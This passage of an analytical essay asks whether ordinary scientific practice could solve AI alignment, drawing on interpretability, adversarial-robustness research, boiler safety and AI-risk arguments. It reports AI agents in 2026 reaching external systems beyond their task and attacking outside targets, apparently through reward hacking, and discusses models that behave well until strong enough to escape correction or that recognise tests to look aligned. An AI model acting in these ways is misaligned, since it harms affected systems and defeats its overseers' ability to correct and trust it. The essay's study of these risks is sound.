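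Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the procedure a network has learned, has a similar history. In 2009 researchers at the University of Montreal generated the images that most strongly activate an artificial neuron. Chris Olah, who has no university degree, developed this kind of work at Google, then OpenAI, then Anthropic. In 2020 he and his colleagues at OpenAI showed how an image network detects cars. One neuron responds when neurons for windows are active in the upper part of the image and neurons for wheels in the lower part. They published this in *Distill*, an online journal that Olah had helped found because ordinary journals had no place for interactive diagrams.

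A later advance also borrowed from universities. Many neurons in a neural network respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. In 2023, Anthropic and other groups separated these responses with a technique called sparse coding, which two neuroscientists had used in 1996 to explain cells in the visual part of the brain. The 27-year gap fits the pattern TRACES found for undirected research.

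Ordinary researchers have since taken up interpretability in large numbers, which is why it tops Silva's list. Their interest is some evidence of its value, but funding may also have drawn them to it. Transformer reports that Dan Hendrycks calls the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability misguided and blames it on Anthropic's leaders and sympathetic funders. Google DeepMind has cut back some of its own work on the subject.

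Ordinary scientific practice deserves only part of the credit for the progress so far. In both cases, people with a specific concern about advanced AI developed a method from work done at universities, and a wider group of researchers then expanded it. Nobody knows how far alignment would have got if the people who developed those methods had worked on something else.

### Did alignment research also speed up AI?

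Richard Ngo argues in *What just happened?* (2026) that alignment researchers did a great deal to make AI more capable. Ngo, who joined OpenAI in 2021, thinks the distinction between alignment and capabilities research has lost most of its meaning. He traces the engineering behind ChatGPT partly to projects that staff had justified on safety grounds. One was WebGPT, which let a language model search the internet. A member of the team later described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". WebGPT's supporters hoped that a model that could look things up would be more honest, and several researchers joined the project because they were interested in alignment.

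The same reasoning supported building bigger models. Amodei told the journalist Karen Hao in 2019 that OpenAI wanted a language model strong enough for people to discuss human values with it. He later led the effort to train GPT-3. Ngo believes that Christiano opposed this plan inside the company and that Irving supported it.

Christiano has defended the work on human feedback. He thinks ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had only trained it to imitate good conversations. Ngo replies that people in an OpenAI study preferred the answers of a small model trained with human feedback to those of a version of GPT-3 more than 100 times its size. But the larger model in the published comparison hadn't been trained to imitate good examples, so the result doesn't really test Christiano's claim. OpenAI also found that human feedback beat imitation in models of the same size, but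 by a smaller margin.

Christiano's other defence concerns an overhang, AI researchers' term for a stock of easy improvements that nobody has yet made. He argues that if developers hold back now, the improvements will come all at once later, when they are more dangerous. Ngo objects that people have used this argument to justify speeding up research methods, investment and public awareness in turn, each time assuming that some other shortage would still slow progress later. If safety researchers find a reason to relieve every shortage, none will remain to slow progress.

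Ngo doesn't claim to know that faster progress has been bad for the world, and parts of his account rest on memory and on what colleagues told him. But if he is broadly right, a dedicated alignment effort can make a solution necessary sooner as well as available sooner. If human feedback brought a solution two years closer but dangerous systems three years closer, researchers would have made real progress on alignment and still lost a year overall.

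His argument also gives some support to ordinary practice. He says the engineering differs very little from what a far-sighted person interested only in capability would have done. If so, some company would probably have developed training from human feedback anyway, because it made a better product. But this gives no reason to expect companies to develop methods that don't improve a product.

### Would companies do the rest?

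A company pays for its safety work but would suffer only part of the harm that the work prevents. Economists call the part that falls on other people an externality. Suppose a precaution costs $20 million and prevents $100 million of expected harm. If lost customers and lawsuits would make the company bear a tenth of that harm, the precaution saves it only $10 million. A company deciding on financial grounds will therefore skip the precaution, even though taking it would make society as a whole $80 million better off.

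The gap is widest for a catastrophe, because a company can't lose more than it is worth and nobody could sue it after human extinction. Shah's point that the builders would die too is a serious reply. But a developer's fear of his own death doesn't make him account for everyone else's, and he may believe that a competitor will take the risk if he doesn't.

Everyday faults are different, because customers notice them. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, builds a mathematical model of this case. One company provides a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. Events happen in this order:

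1. The provider decides how much safety training to give its model.
2. Each agency negotiates a fee with the provider.
3. Each agency decides how much further safety training to pay for.
4. The agencies compete for customers.

Tsoy assumes that an agency's cost per sale is a + b/n<sup>β</sup>, where n is the effective amount of safety data, a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b measures how costly accidents are, and β measures how quickly training reduces accidents. If β is one half, an agency needs four times as much data to halve the accident cost. The provider's data helps every agency, but each example helps an agency less than one it collects for its own use.

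The agencies tend to invest more than would maximise the industry's total profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from the others, so part of its gain comes at their expense, and they respond by investing too. The provider may invest too little, because it has to share the benefit. Say it could spend $2 million on training that saves each of three agencies $1 million. The provider and agencies together would gain $1 million after costs, but if negotiation gives the provider only half of the savings, it receives $1.5 million and doesn't do the training. In Tsoy's model, a legal minimum for safety raises investment, though a strict one cuts profits and might drive the provider out of the market.

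This supports the optimists' view of present faults, at least for the firms that deal with customers. But the model explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks. It also assumes that more safety data steadily reduces accidents and never makes the product less useful, and that the firms bear the cost of the accidents that remain. None of these assumptions holds for an AI system that behaves well until it is too powerful to stop. The provider would have to align such a system, and it is the one company in the model that may underinvest.

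OpenAI acknowledged part of this gap when it gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project in February 2026. It said that outside researchers can pursue ideas that "may not align neatly with any one organisation’s roadmap", Business Today reports. The developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, also runs a fund for outside research. One round gave 11 recipients a little over $5 million in total, according to the forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. These contributions are useful but tiny compared with what the companies spend on building AI.

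Company researchers also can't publish everything they find. From around 2022, as OpenAI and DeepMind turned to products, they became stricter about what staff could release. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for anything unflattering, and that most comments from outside the research team were about appearances, not quality. He said this affected which projects people would start, since nobody wants to spend months on a paper the company won't release. A former OpenAI researcher also said the bar was much lower for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. If so, the alignment results companies publish give outsiders a somewhat rosy picture.

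Companies can still start a dedicated effort when their leaders want one. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The team's goal was to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligent AI within four years. OpenAI promised it 20 percent of the computing power the company had already secured, which few universities could have matched.

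Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team ten months after announcing it, moving its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. *Fortune* reported soon afterwards, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received its 20 percent and that the company had repeatedly refused its requests for more. Leike moved to Anthropic to continue the work.

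## What happened when machine learning took up adversarial robustness?

Alignment research has drawn on both dedicated efforts and ordinary practice, so we can't infer from its record how far ordinary practice would get alone. Research on adversarial robustness comes closer to a test. Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to keep giving correct answers when somebody alters its inputs to mislead it. Since 2013 researchers have studied it with ordinary grants, published at the main machine learning conferences and competed on a public leaderboard. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a four-year programme on the subject, but nobody had the job of working on the problem until it was solved.

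### The bus and the ostrich

In 2013 Christian Szegedy, a researcher at Google, and his colleagues took a photograph of a school bus that a neural network had labelled correctly. They changed the pixels so slightly that a person couldn't see the difference, and the network then labelled the picture an ostrich. They found a change like this for every picture they tried.

To find an adversarial example, an attacker calculates how a small change in each pixel value would affect the network's error, moves every value slightly in the direction that increases the error, and repeats. Each change is tiny, but there are thousands of them and their effects add up. Suppose a network's score for "bus" were a weighted sum of 3,072 pixel values between 0 and 1, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. Moving every value by 0.03 in the worst direction would lower the score by about 0.92. Random changes of the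 same size would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the score by less than 0.02. Real networks are more complicated, and researchers still don't fully understand why they are so easy to fool.

Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 photographs in ten categories, such as cats, ships and trucks. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels, and each pixel has three colour values from 0 to 255. In the standard test, the attacker may change each value by at most 8. A model's ordinary accuracy is the share of the 10,000 test photographs that it labels correctly. Its robust accuracy is the share that it labels correctly whatever changes the attacker makes within that limit.

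Nobody can try every possible change to a photograph, so researchers run strong attacks and count the photographs the model still labels correctly under all of them. This count can be too high but never too low, because the attacks may miss changes that would fool the model. If a model labels 94 of 100 photographs correctly and an attacker finds a misleading change for 20 of those 94, the model's measured robust accuracy is 74 percent. If a better attacker later fools it on five more, the figure drops to 69 percent, although the model hasn't changed.

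### Defences that got through review

The most successful defence is adversarial training, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2014 and Aleksander Madry and colleagues at MIT strengthened in 2017. It works like this:

1. Take a batch of training photographs.
2. For each one, search for the allowed change that most increases the network's error.
3. Adjust the network so that it labels the changed photographs correctly.
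4. Repeat, searching for new changes that fool the adjusted network.

In symbols, the developer looks for the network settings θ that achieve min<sub>θ</sub> E[max<sub>δ</sub> L(θ, x + δ, y)]. Here x is a photograph, y its correct label, δ the attacker's change, L the error and E an average over the training photographs. The attacker chooses δ to make the error as large as possible, and the developer chooses θ to make the average of these worst-case errors as small as possible. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that the usual ten-step search for δ makes each step of training take nine times as much computation.

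Other researchers proposed different defences, and the leading conferences accepted many of them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine that ICLR had accepted that year. The defences' creators claimed that they would withstand an attacker who knew everything about the network, but offered no proof. Seven of the nine shared a flaw. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of these completely and the seventh partly, and published the result in February, before the conference met. Madry's method didn't have the flaw, and its results held up.

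These defences stopped the standard attack without making the network more robust. The attack depends on knowing which changes to a picture increase the network's error. Some defences hid this information, for example by altering each picture at random before the network processed it. The attack then failed, but misleading pictures still existed, and an attacker could find them by averaging over many random alterations. Letting the attacker change a picture without limit can reveal this problem. The attack should then always succeed, since the attacker can replace a cat with a dog. If it fails, it is too weak to show whether the network is robust.

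Reviewers saw a table of failed attacks, but they usually couldn't tell whether a competent attacker would have done better. To find out, someone has to take the code and spend days trying to break it, which is a lot to ask of an unpaid referee. Athalye and colleagues point out that a critic has to find only one successful attack, while a defender has to show that there are none.

Researchers did learn from this. In 2017 hardly any of them tested a defence against attacks designed specifically for it, but by 2020 nearly all did. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined thirteen more defences from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. All thirteen fell well short of their creators' claims, and most gave no protection. Breaking them required no new techniques. Often the creators had tested their defence with an attack that had beaten an earlier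 one, without adapting the attack to their own. One defence deliberately scrambled the direction information, two years after Athalye and colleagues had explained why that doesn't work.

Tramèr and colleagues picked the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so they aren't a random sample, and we can't conclude that every defence of the period was worthless. But the team chose them before knowing which would fail. Across both studies, 20 of 22 peer-reviewed defences failed at least in part.

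### The record in numbers

RobustBench, a leaderboard that academic researchers started in 2020, made it harder to overstate a model's robustness. It tests models with the same four attacks, so developers no longer choose their own test. The table shows the most robust CIFAR-10 model in selected years.

| Year | Robust accuracy | Ordinary accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Undefended network, for comparison | 0% | 95% |
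| 2018 | 44% | 87% |
| 2019 | 60% | 90% |
| 2020 | 66% | 91% |
| 2023 | 71% | 93% |
| 2024 | 75% | 94% |
| July 2026 | 75% (same model) | 94% |

Madry's 2018 entry used adversarial training, and so did the models that set the later records. Researchers improved on it mainly by using larger networks and more training images. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, but Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.7 percent in 2024 with a model trained on hundreds of millions of synthetic ones. People who wanted to generate better images developed the programs that made them, which is a good example of ordinary research helping with a problem it wasn't aimed at.

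Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated how well people would do. Three members of their team looked at the 2,629 altered pictures that had fooled their best network. If people would label the other 7,371 correctly, their overall score would be about 90 percent. This rough estimate is probably high, because the attacker was trying to fool the network, not people.

Some of the people's mistakes were reasonable, because the attacker had changed what the picture showed. Bartoldson and colleagues judged that 727 of the pictures no longer clearly showed the original object, so 100 percent was never a sensible target, even though the test had looked well defined. With those pictures removed, the network scored 79 percent and people about 96. The researchers also predicted that with larger networks and more data, existing methods would plateau near 90 percent. Reaching human level that way would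 need about 10<sup>30</sup> arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time.

Robust models also make more ordinary mistakes. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compares the 98 defended CIFAR-10 models on the leaderboard with undefended ones. The most robust model mislabels 6.4 percent of unaltered photographs, while the best undefended model mislabels 0.5 percent. Part of the difference comes from network design. On average, the defended models trail the best undefended model by 12 percentage points, but undefended networks of the same or similar design by about 7.6. Robust accuracy is lower on ImageNet, a collection of larger and more varied photographs, where the leading model reaches 62 percent even though the attacker may change each value by only half as much.

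Researchers wrote a great many papers on adversarial examples. Carlini (2018) published a reading list for newcomers, and by late 2019 it linked to a fuller list of more than 1,000 papers. According to Waseda University's *New pages*, the full list had 13,697 entries when it stopped updating in September 2025. That count includes papers on attacks and on other kinds of model, so the number about protecting image classifiers is much smaller.

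### Was this success or failure?

The work succeeded in some ways. Researchers raised robust accuracy from zero to 75 percent, closing about two-thirds of the gap between Madry's model and the estimated human level. They also found their own mistakes quickly and in public. Tramèr and colleagues contacted the creators of all thirteen defences they had attacked, and everyone who replied accepted that the attacks worked. The two sides of the amyloid debate probably would not settle a disagreement that fast.

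This self-correction depended on a few people, though. Nicholas Carlini helped write both re-examinations and the guide *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), which advises researchers on testing defences. He and his co-authors specialised in breaking other people's work. Nobody had assigned them this task, and the conferences had no procedure that would have done it without them.

More disappointingly, the problem is still open. A student can understand it in an afternoon, and anyone with a modest computer can test a proposed solution. Yet in July 2026 Bunzel found no model on the leaderboard newer than 2024. The method may be close to its limits, but researchers have also moved on to language models, which are more useful and more fashionable. Ordinary scientific practice leaves them free to do that whether or not they have solved the earlier problem.

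*Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025; published by ICML in 2026) argues that the newer problems are harder to define and solve, and that the results are harder to evaluate. With an image classifier, researchers can agree that a cat labelled "dog" is a mistake and that an attacker may change each pixel value by at most 8. A general-purpose model has no single task, so people have to judge whether an answer is harmful, and they may disagree. Companies also update their models without saying what has changed, which makes earlier results difficult to reproduce. Rando and colleagues warn that another decade of work may produce little meaningful progress.

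Rando and colleagues discuss several objections, including that small pixel changes were always a toy problem and researchers are finally tackling what matters, and that newer models are plainly harder to mislead. They reply that models have improved on typical attempts but hardly at all in the worst case. They recommend going back to narrow, precisely defined problems, and add that if researchers can't solve those, there is little hope for the vaguer ones. I wouldn't rely too heavily on that last claim as a forecast for alignment, since a narrow problem can demand more than practical safety does. For example, a factory that sorts parts by camera may never need a classifier that withstands every possible change, because it can keep attackers away from the camera.

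### Would better incentives have helped?

Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, blames slow progress on defences on the way research is rewarded. Zhang counted the papers cited by 16 reviews of AI security and found 644 on attacks and 518 on defences. Researchers who need publications have a reason to favour attacks, because an attack is publishable if it works once under conditions that suit the attacker. A defence has to work against many attacks without making the model much worse, and a later paper may still overturn it.

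The reasoning is convincing, but the count is weaker evidence. It covers AI security generally, including the theft of models and private data, and it depends heavily on which reviews Zhang included. One review of attacks cites 172 attack papers and 5 defence papers, while one on provable robustness cites 19 attack papers and 162 defence papers. Zhang also acknowledges that companies may keep their defences private.

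In the same data, defence papers slightly outnumber attack papers at NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML, the conferences that accepted the 22 defences in the two re-examinations. These conferences had plenty of defence papers, but too few of the defences worked. Simply rewarding more defence papers could have produced more false claims. Zhang's call for more realistic testing seems more useful, as does paying someone to attack a defence before others rely on it.

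### How alignment differs

Companies had little reason to make their models robust. *Ares* (2022) describes a survey in which most organisations knew about adversarial examples, but practitioners lacked tools for studying them and remarked that the threat "looks futuristic". Adversarial training would have cost a company more and produced a model that made more mistakes on ordinary inputs, to stop attacks the company didn't expect. By contrast, customers complain when a chatbot flatters them or invents facts. Companies may therefore fix alignment faults that customers can see faster than the robustness record suggests, though the record may be a fair guide to faults that customers can't see.

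An image classifier also has to withstand an attacker looking for its weakest point, whereas an AI system that is trying to help its developers needn't work against anyone. But training can put similar pressure on the scoring procedure through reward hacking, even if nobody set out to fool it. A misaligned model may also deliberately look for weaknesses in its developers' checks.

In another respect, alignment is harder. Carlini and his colleagues could prove their point with a picture of a cat that the network classified as a dog, because anyone could see the mistake. If an AI system's developers can't evaluate its advice, a critic who suspects a fault may have no such simple evidence to show them.

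We also don't know what a dedicated effort would have achieved, because nobody ran one for the whole period. The director of such an effort might well have backed one of the seven flawed defences in early 2018. But she could have employed people to attack each defence before announcing it, and kept some of them working on image classifiers after 2024.

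## Can alignment be solved by trial and error?

At least twenty peer-reviewed defences against adversarial examples failed, and the only harm was some mislabelled photographs. Researchers read about the attacks and tried again. Engineers have often had to learn from failures that killed people, and they have still made many dangerous machines safe, though this can take a long time, as it did with steam boilers.

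### What it took to make boilers safe

*Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) estimates how often steam pressure burst the boilers of steamboats on the Mississippi and the other western rivers of the United States. Its figures imply about 240 explosions and 2,500 deaths between 1825 and 1852. The table averages its yearly rates over three periods. A person-mile is one mile travelled by one passenger or crew member.

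| Period | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1825–1829 | 44 | 238 |
| 1847–1851 | 9 | 105 |
| 1853–1860 | 2 | 28 |

Congress passed its first boiler safety law in 1838, after an explosion near Cincinnati killed 151 people. It gave inspectors no standards to apply, and their only income was a $5 fee from the owner for each inspection. Langlois and colleagues found that the law made no measurable difference. A second law, in 1852, created a federal inspection service. Its inspectors tested each boiler every year with water at one and a half times the working pressure, and they could license engineers and order repairs. If the earlier trend had continued, there would have been about 22 explosions in 1853, but there were five. By 1860 the gap had narrowed to about ten expected explosions and six actual ones, so the law may partly have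 brought forward improvements that were coming anyway.

The explosion rate had already fallen by about 80 percent before the second law. Mechanics had made many small improvements, such as a pump that kept feeding water to the boiler while the boat stood at a dock. Research helped too, but slowly. In the 1830s a federally funded team at the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia blew up test boilers in a quarry and disproved several popular theories about explosions. The institute printed only 500 separate copies of the report, and people went on arguing about the causes. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents issued a report with long extracts from the study and printed 10,000 copies. Langlois and colleagues suspect that this research did more for safety than the laws did. Their statistics can't confirm that, because they measure only the effect of the laws.

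Neither rules nor knowledge helped much when somebody had a strong reason to take a risk. In 1865 the captain of the steamboat *Sultana* was short of money and had a bulging boiler patched instead of waiting a few days for a new one. The government was paying him to carry soldiers, so he then took on as many as 2,300 of them on a boat meant for 376 passengers. Three boilers burst. *The Greatest Maritime Disaster in U.S. History*, from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), puts the deaths at 1,500 to 1,900.

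On land, insurers did much of the inspecting. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, had to pay for explosions, so it had good reason to find cracks first. Fitch, in *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, reports that inspection took about half of a boiler insurer's premium income. In the ten years to 1915, inspectors found nearly 1.7 million defects, about 184,000 of them dangerous. These are an insurance man's figures, but they give some idea of how many faults people can find before anything explodes. Insurers weren't enough by themselves, though. Hartford's records for 1880, reprinted in Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*, list 170 explosions and 259 deaths in the United States.

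ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* counts more than 2,000 boiler explosions in the decade after ASME was founded in 1880. After an explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people in 1905, the state adopted boiler rules. ASME followed with a general code in 1914, over protests from some manufacturers and railway managers. Forty-nine states and every Canadian province have since made parts of it law. Inspection can also come from industry. Fressoz's *Political economy of safety standards* compares nineteenth-century France, where a government office set boiler standards, with Britain, which left safety to industry. British insurers ended up with far more resources for the job than the French officials had.

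Airlines have also become much safer. Arnold Barnett of MIT and Jan Reig Torra calculated that a passenger's risk of being killed fell from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. By Boeing's count, Western-built commercial jets have had more than 600 fatal accidents since 1959. Independent investigators look for the cause of a crash, and regulators can then order changes to every aircraft of that type. Even in this system, investigating one crash sometimes doesn't prevent another. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, airlines kept flying the others until regulators grounded them after a second crash the following March. The two crashes killed 346 people.

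### Why the first try might have to work

All these improvements depended on somebody surviving to make them. In 2022 Yudkowsky published a long list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone, and most of it rests on the claim that with AI nobody would survive the decisive failure. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. At some level of ability, a misaligned AI system could escape correction, meaning that people could no longer stop it, retrain it or undo the damage.
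2. Sooner or later, somebody will run a system at that level.
3. Developers can't practise on misaligned systems at that level, because a failed attempt would be the catastrophe itself. They have to develop their methods on weaker systems.
4. Success with weaker systems is poor evidence about stronger ones. New faults may appear only with greater ability, and a system may behave well because it recognises a test.
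5. The methods therefore have to work the first time it matters, without good evidence beforehand that they will.

Yudkowsky, one of the field's best-known pessimists, accepts that science would solve alignment eventually if people could survive their mistakes. With a hundred years and unlimited retries, he expects that people would find out which ideas work, and the answer might turn out to be simple. As an example, he points out that for decades most neural network researchers used a fragile function called the sigmoid, when max(x, 0), which returns x if it is positive and zero otherwise, works far better. He also doesn't require perfection, and would accept a powerful system with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people.

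The fourth premise needs the most defence. Yudkowsky points out that a system will change its behaviour to look aligned only when it is capable enough to see the advantage. If we know nothing else about the order in which the problems of superintelligence appear, we might guess that this one comes about halfway through. About half of the problems would then first appear in systems that may already be misleading their developers. The fraction is only a guess, but it seems plausible that some problems would first appear that late.

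Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, gives a different reason. He expects an AI system's abilities to spread quickly into new areas at some point, while its alignment doesn't spread with them. He compares this to human evolution, in which natural selection favoured people who had more children but produced people clever enough to invent contraceptives. In 2022 Soares reviewed a number of research proposals and concluded that most didn't address this problem. One proposal was to train a second system to report what the first one knows. Soares thinks its reports would become unreliable just when the first system started using concepts that the second couldn't decode. If the second system kept up, developers would have to align it too.

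Soares presents these as brief reactions and says he has probably misunderstood some of the proposals. He has an imaginary critic point out an obvious weakness in the comparison with evolution. Natural selection never tried to make people care about having as many descendants as possible, whereas developers can watch for misaligned goals during training and correct them. Soares replies that nobody has explained how such corrections would survive a rapid gain in ability. This is a fair reply, though nobody has shown that the corrections would fail.

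In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare alignment to launching a space probe. Engineers can test the parts on the ground, but nobody can repair the probe after launch. Some very complicated spacecraft have still worked on the first try. The James Webb Space Telescope had 344 parts or steps whose failure could have ended the mission, and it unfolded correctly far beyond the reach of any repair crew. But NASA knew the physics, could test the mechanisms on the ground, and could delay the launch, which came more than a decade behind the original schedule. Alignment researchers have no comparable theory, and their competitors may not wait if they need more time.

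### Could an easy problem still be fatal?

The first-try argument doesn't require alignment to be especially hard. Chris Olah drew a scale of how hard alignment might be, with the steam engine near the easy end. Evan Hubinger has written that developers can succeed if they only have to train away faults that are easy to detect. Michael Dickens, who writes about AI risk, disagrees.

Developers could find and fix every fault in one AI system, then build a stronger one with a new fault that kills us before they can fix it, even if a little trial and error would have been enough. Dickens illustrates this with early steam engines. Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698, and in 1769 the French engineer Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle without brakes and, according to a story that may not be true, ran it into a wall. Earlier steam engines had been stationary, so none had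 needed brakes. Dickens asks us to imagine building that vehicle in 1765, knowing that any serious mistake will kill us. The problem is easy by later standards, but we might well forget the brakes.

Cugnot's experience is a poor example of a fatal first mistake, because his vehicle moved at about walking pace. If it did hit the wall, he could learn that it needed brakes with little harm done. Dickens stipulates that the first mistake is fatal, so his example isn't evidence about whether AI will be like that. It does explain why calling a problem easy isn't very reassuring, since people usually call a problem easy when they solved it after a few tries. In his other scenario, which doesn't require a technical surprise, the leading company knows how to align its system, but the work takes time and the company skips some of it to stay ahead of a competitor. The captain of the *Sultana* made a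 similar choice about his boiler.

### Questions that nobody can test

Other technologies have raised questions that were too expensive or dangerous to settle by experiment. In 1972 the physicist Alvin Weinberg, in *Science and Trans-Science*, proposed the term "trans-scientific" for factual questions that people can ask of science but that science can't answer. One of his examples was whether low doses of radiation cause mutations. If the effect is proportional to the dose, a yearly dose close to what regulators then accepted would raise the mutation rate in mice by half a percent. Detecting an increase that small with 95 percent confidence would take about eight billion mice.

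Another was the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident. Engineers can combine the failure rates of the individual parts into an estimate, such as one accident per ten million years of operation. To check it directly, somebody would have to run a thousand reactors for ten thousand years, and even then we would expect only one accident. The estimate also leaves out any kind of failure nobody thought of. Weinberg notes that engineers usually build and test a full-scale prototype of a jet engine, but can't do this for a huge dam.

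With AI, the number of trials is less of an obstacle. If n independent tests produce no failures, we can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Three million tests without a failure would therefore put the rate below one in a million, and a company can run three million tests on a chatbot. But the calculation assumes that the tests are a fair sample of real use. Suppose a misaligned model misbehaves in a test only when it fails to recognise it as one. If that happens independently in one test out of ten, 30 tests will expose the model about 96 percent of the time, but if the model always recognises tests, three million won't expose it.

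A letter to the journal *Minerva*, also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, complained that Weinberg had mixed up questions science can never answer with ones it can't answer yet. Whether a very capable system is aligned looks more like a question science can't answer yet. If researchers could reliably read a network's goals from its internal workings, they wouldn't have to depend on how it behaves in tests. Until they can, somebody has to decide whether to release each new model. For such decisions, Weinberg recommended formal hearings, like those for reactor licences, in which opponents can cross-examine the applicant's experts before a board decides.

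### Learning before the decisive try

In a 2022 reply to Yudkowsky's list, Christiano agreed that alignment has to work on the first critical try, but denied that people can't learn from experiments and failures before then. This objection addresses the weakest part of the argument. The third premise rules out practising on a misaligned system that could escape, but not on one that is nearly as capable. If progress is gradual, as Shah expects, there will be many of these less capable systems. Methods that worked on each of the last ten models would then have to keep working through only one more small increase in capability.

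But a small step can still cross a threshold. The misaligned system that Shah described, which behaves well until it is strong enough to take over, might reach that point by becoming only a few percent more capable. Gradual progress helps less with a fault that stays hidden until the system has an opportunity to act on it than with faults that grow along with ability, such as careless errors.

But the system would have to recognise its opportunity. If its first real attempt has a one in five chance of success, it will probably fail and give everyone a warning. The system could wait for better odds, but developers replace their models every few months, so it may be replaced first. Early failed attempts therefore seem fairly likely, unless systems go very quickly from having no chance to an excellent one.

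Researchers can also practise on present models, as Hubinger does when he makes models misaligned on purpose. Yudkowsky thinks this helps only if researchers can predict which faults will matter, reproduce them early, and find remedies that still work on the stronger system. Soares supports interpretability research but suspects that present tools won't be able to follow the concepts of a much more capable system. These are reasons to doubt that practice will be enough, but neither man says it is useless. *Isn't it important to race ahead so we can do alignment research?*, in the online supplement to their book, says that existing models offer enough to occupy researchers for decades. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that companies should stop building stronger ones, but researchers who reject that conclusion can still work on the existing models.

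### The failures of 2026

Between April and September 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing or training repeatedly reached external computer systems they were not supposed to reach. These incidents were the best test so far of whether early failures lead to a response.

| Developer | When it happened | When it came to light | What the developer did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, the company affected, announced it on 16 July; OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July | Paused the training that prepares its latest models for release for two weeks; held back its largest planned training run until 28 August |
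| Anthropic | From April | Anthropic disclosed it on 30 July | Halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability; paused riskier training environments for several weeks |
| OpenAI | 20 September | OpenAI reported it by 25 September | Stopped the training run; then paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models |

The response was substantial. Training pauses are expensive for companies in a race, and OpenAI said it would end the last one only when it was confident in additional safeguards. The Associated Press linked that pause to incidents over the summer, not to the one on 20 September. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. No one had died when the companies reacted, so in that respect they acted much earlier than steamboat owners did.

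The delays are less reassuring. OpenAI took a week after the July attack ended to establish that its own agents had probably carried it out, and by then Hugging Face had already announced the attack. More than three months passed between the first of Anthropic's incidents and its disclosure. These responses came soon enough this time, but a system able to do irreversible harm within a day would leave no time for this kind of correction.

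The first round of repairs didn't end the problem either. The next incident came 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August. UK AISI's results, which The Next Web reported in September, also point to a persistent fault. With OpenAI's safeguards against hacking switched off, an early version of GPT-6 Astra attacked simulated targets outside its task in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures count completed attacks, and a more capable model will complete more of the attacks it starts, so Astra may not have been more inclined to attack.

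METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the July attack and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the test scored them. That resembles reward hacking more than a plan to escape human control. The incident is therefore good evidence that developers respond to obvious failures, but it provides little evidence about faults that a system is trying to hide. We also know only about incidents that somebody noticed.

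If AI safety develops as boiler safety did, the next step is inspection by people who don't depend on the owner's goodwill. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, and six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so it is weaker on paper than the steamboat law of 1838.

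Even a strong inspection service would need a suitable test. The inspectors of 1852 could safely test a boiler well above its working pressure by filling it with water. Water hardly compresses, so a boiler that fails the test usually leaks or splits rather than exploding violently. Nobody has yet found a comparable way to test an AI system beyond the level of ability at which people will use it while ensuring that a failure does no harm.

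## Could the solution come in time?

Even if somebody invents a safe way to test very capable AI systems, it may come too late. The need for a solution to alignment begins when AI systems outperform whoever checks them. Forecasters rarely estimate when that will happen, but they have estimated dates for several milestones near it.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of AI experts and of superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting contests. Metaculus is a website where anyone can submit a forecast. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) comes from a small research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo. He has moved his forecast for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Geoffrey Irving of Resolution gave his estimate in an August 2026 interview with Tom Reed of 80,000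 Hours.

| Forecaster | What has to happen | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Irving | Full superintelligence | 2028–2029 |
| Kokotajlo | A leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code | Mid-2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | The first general AI system | October 2032 |
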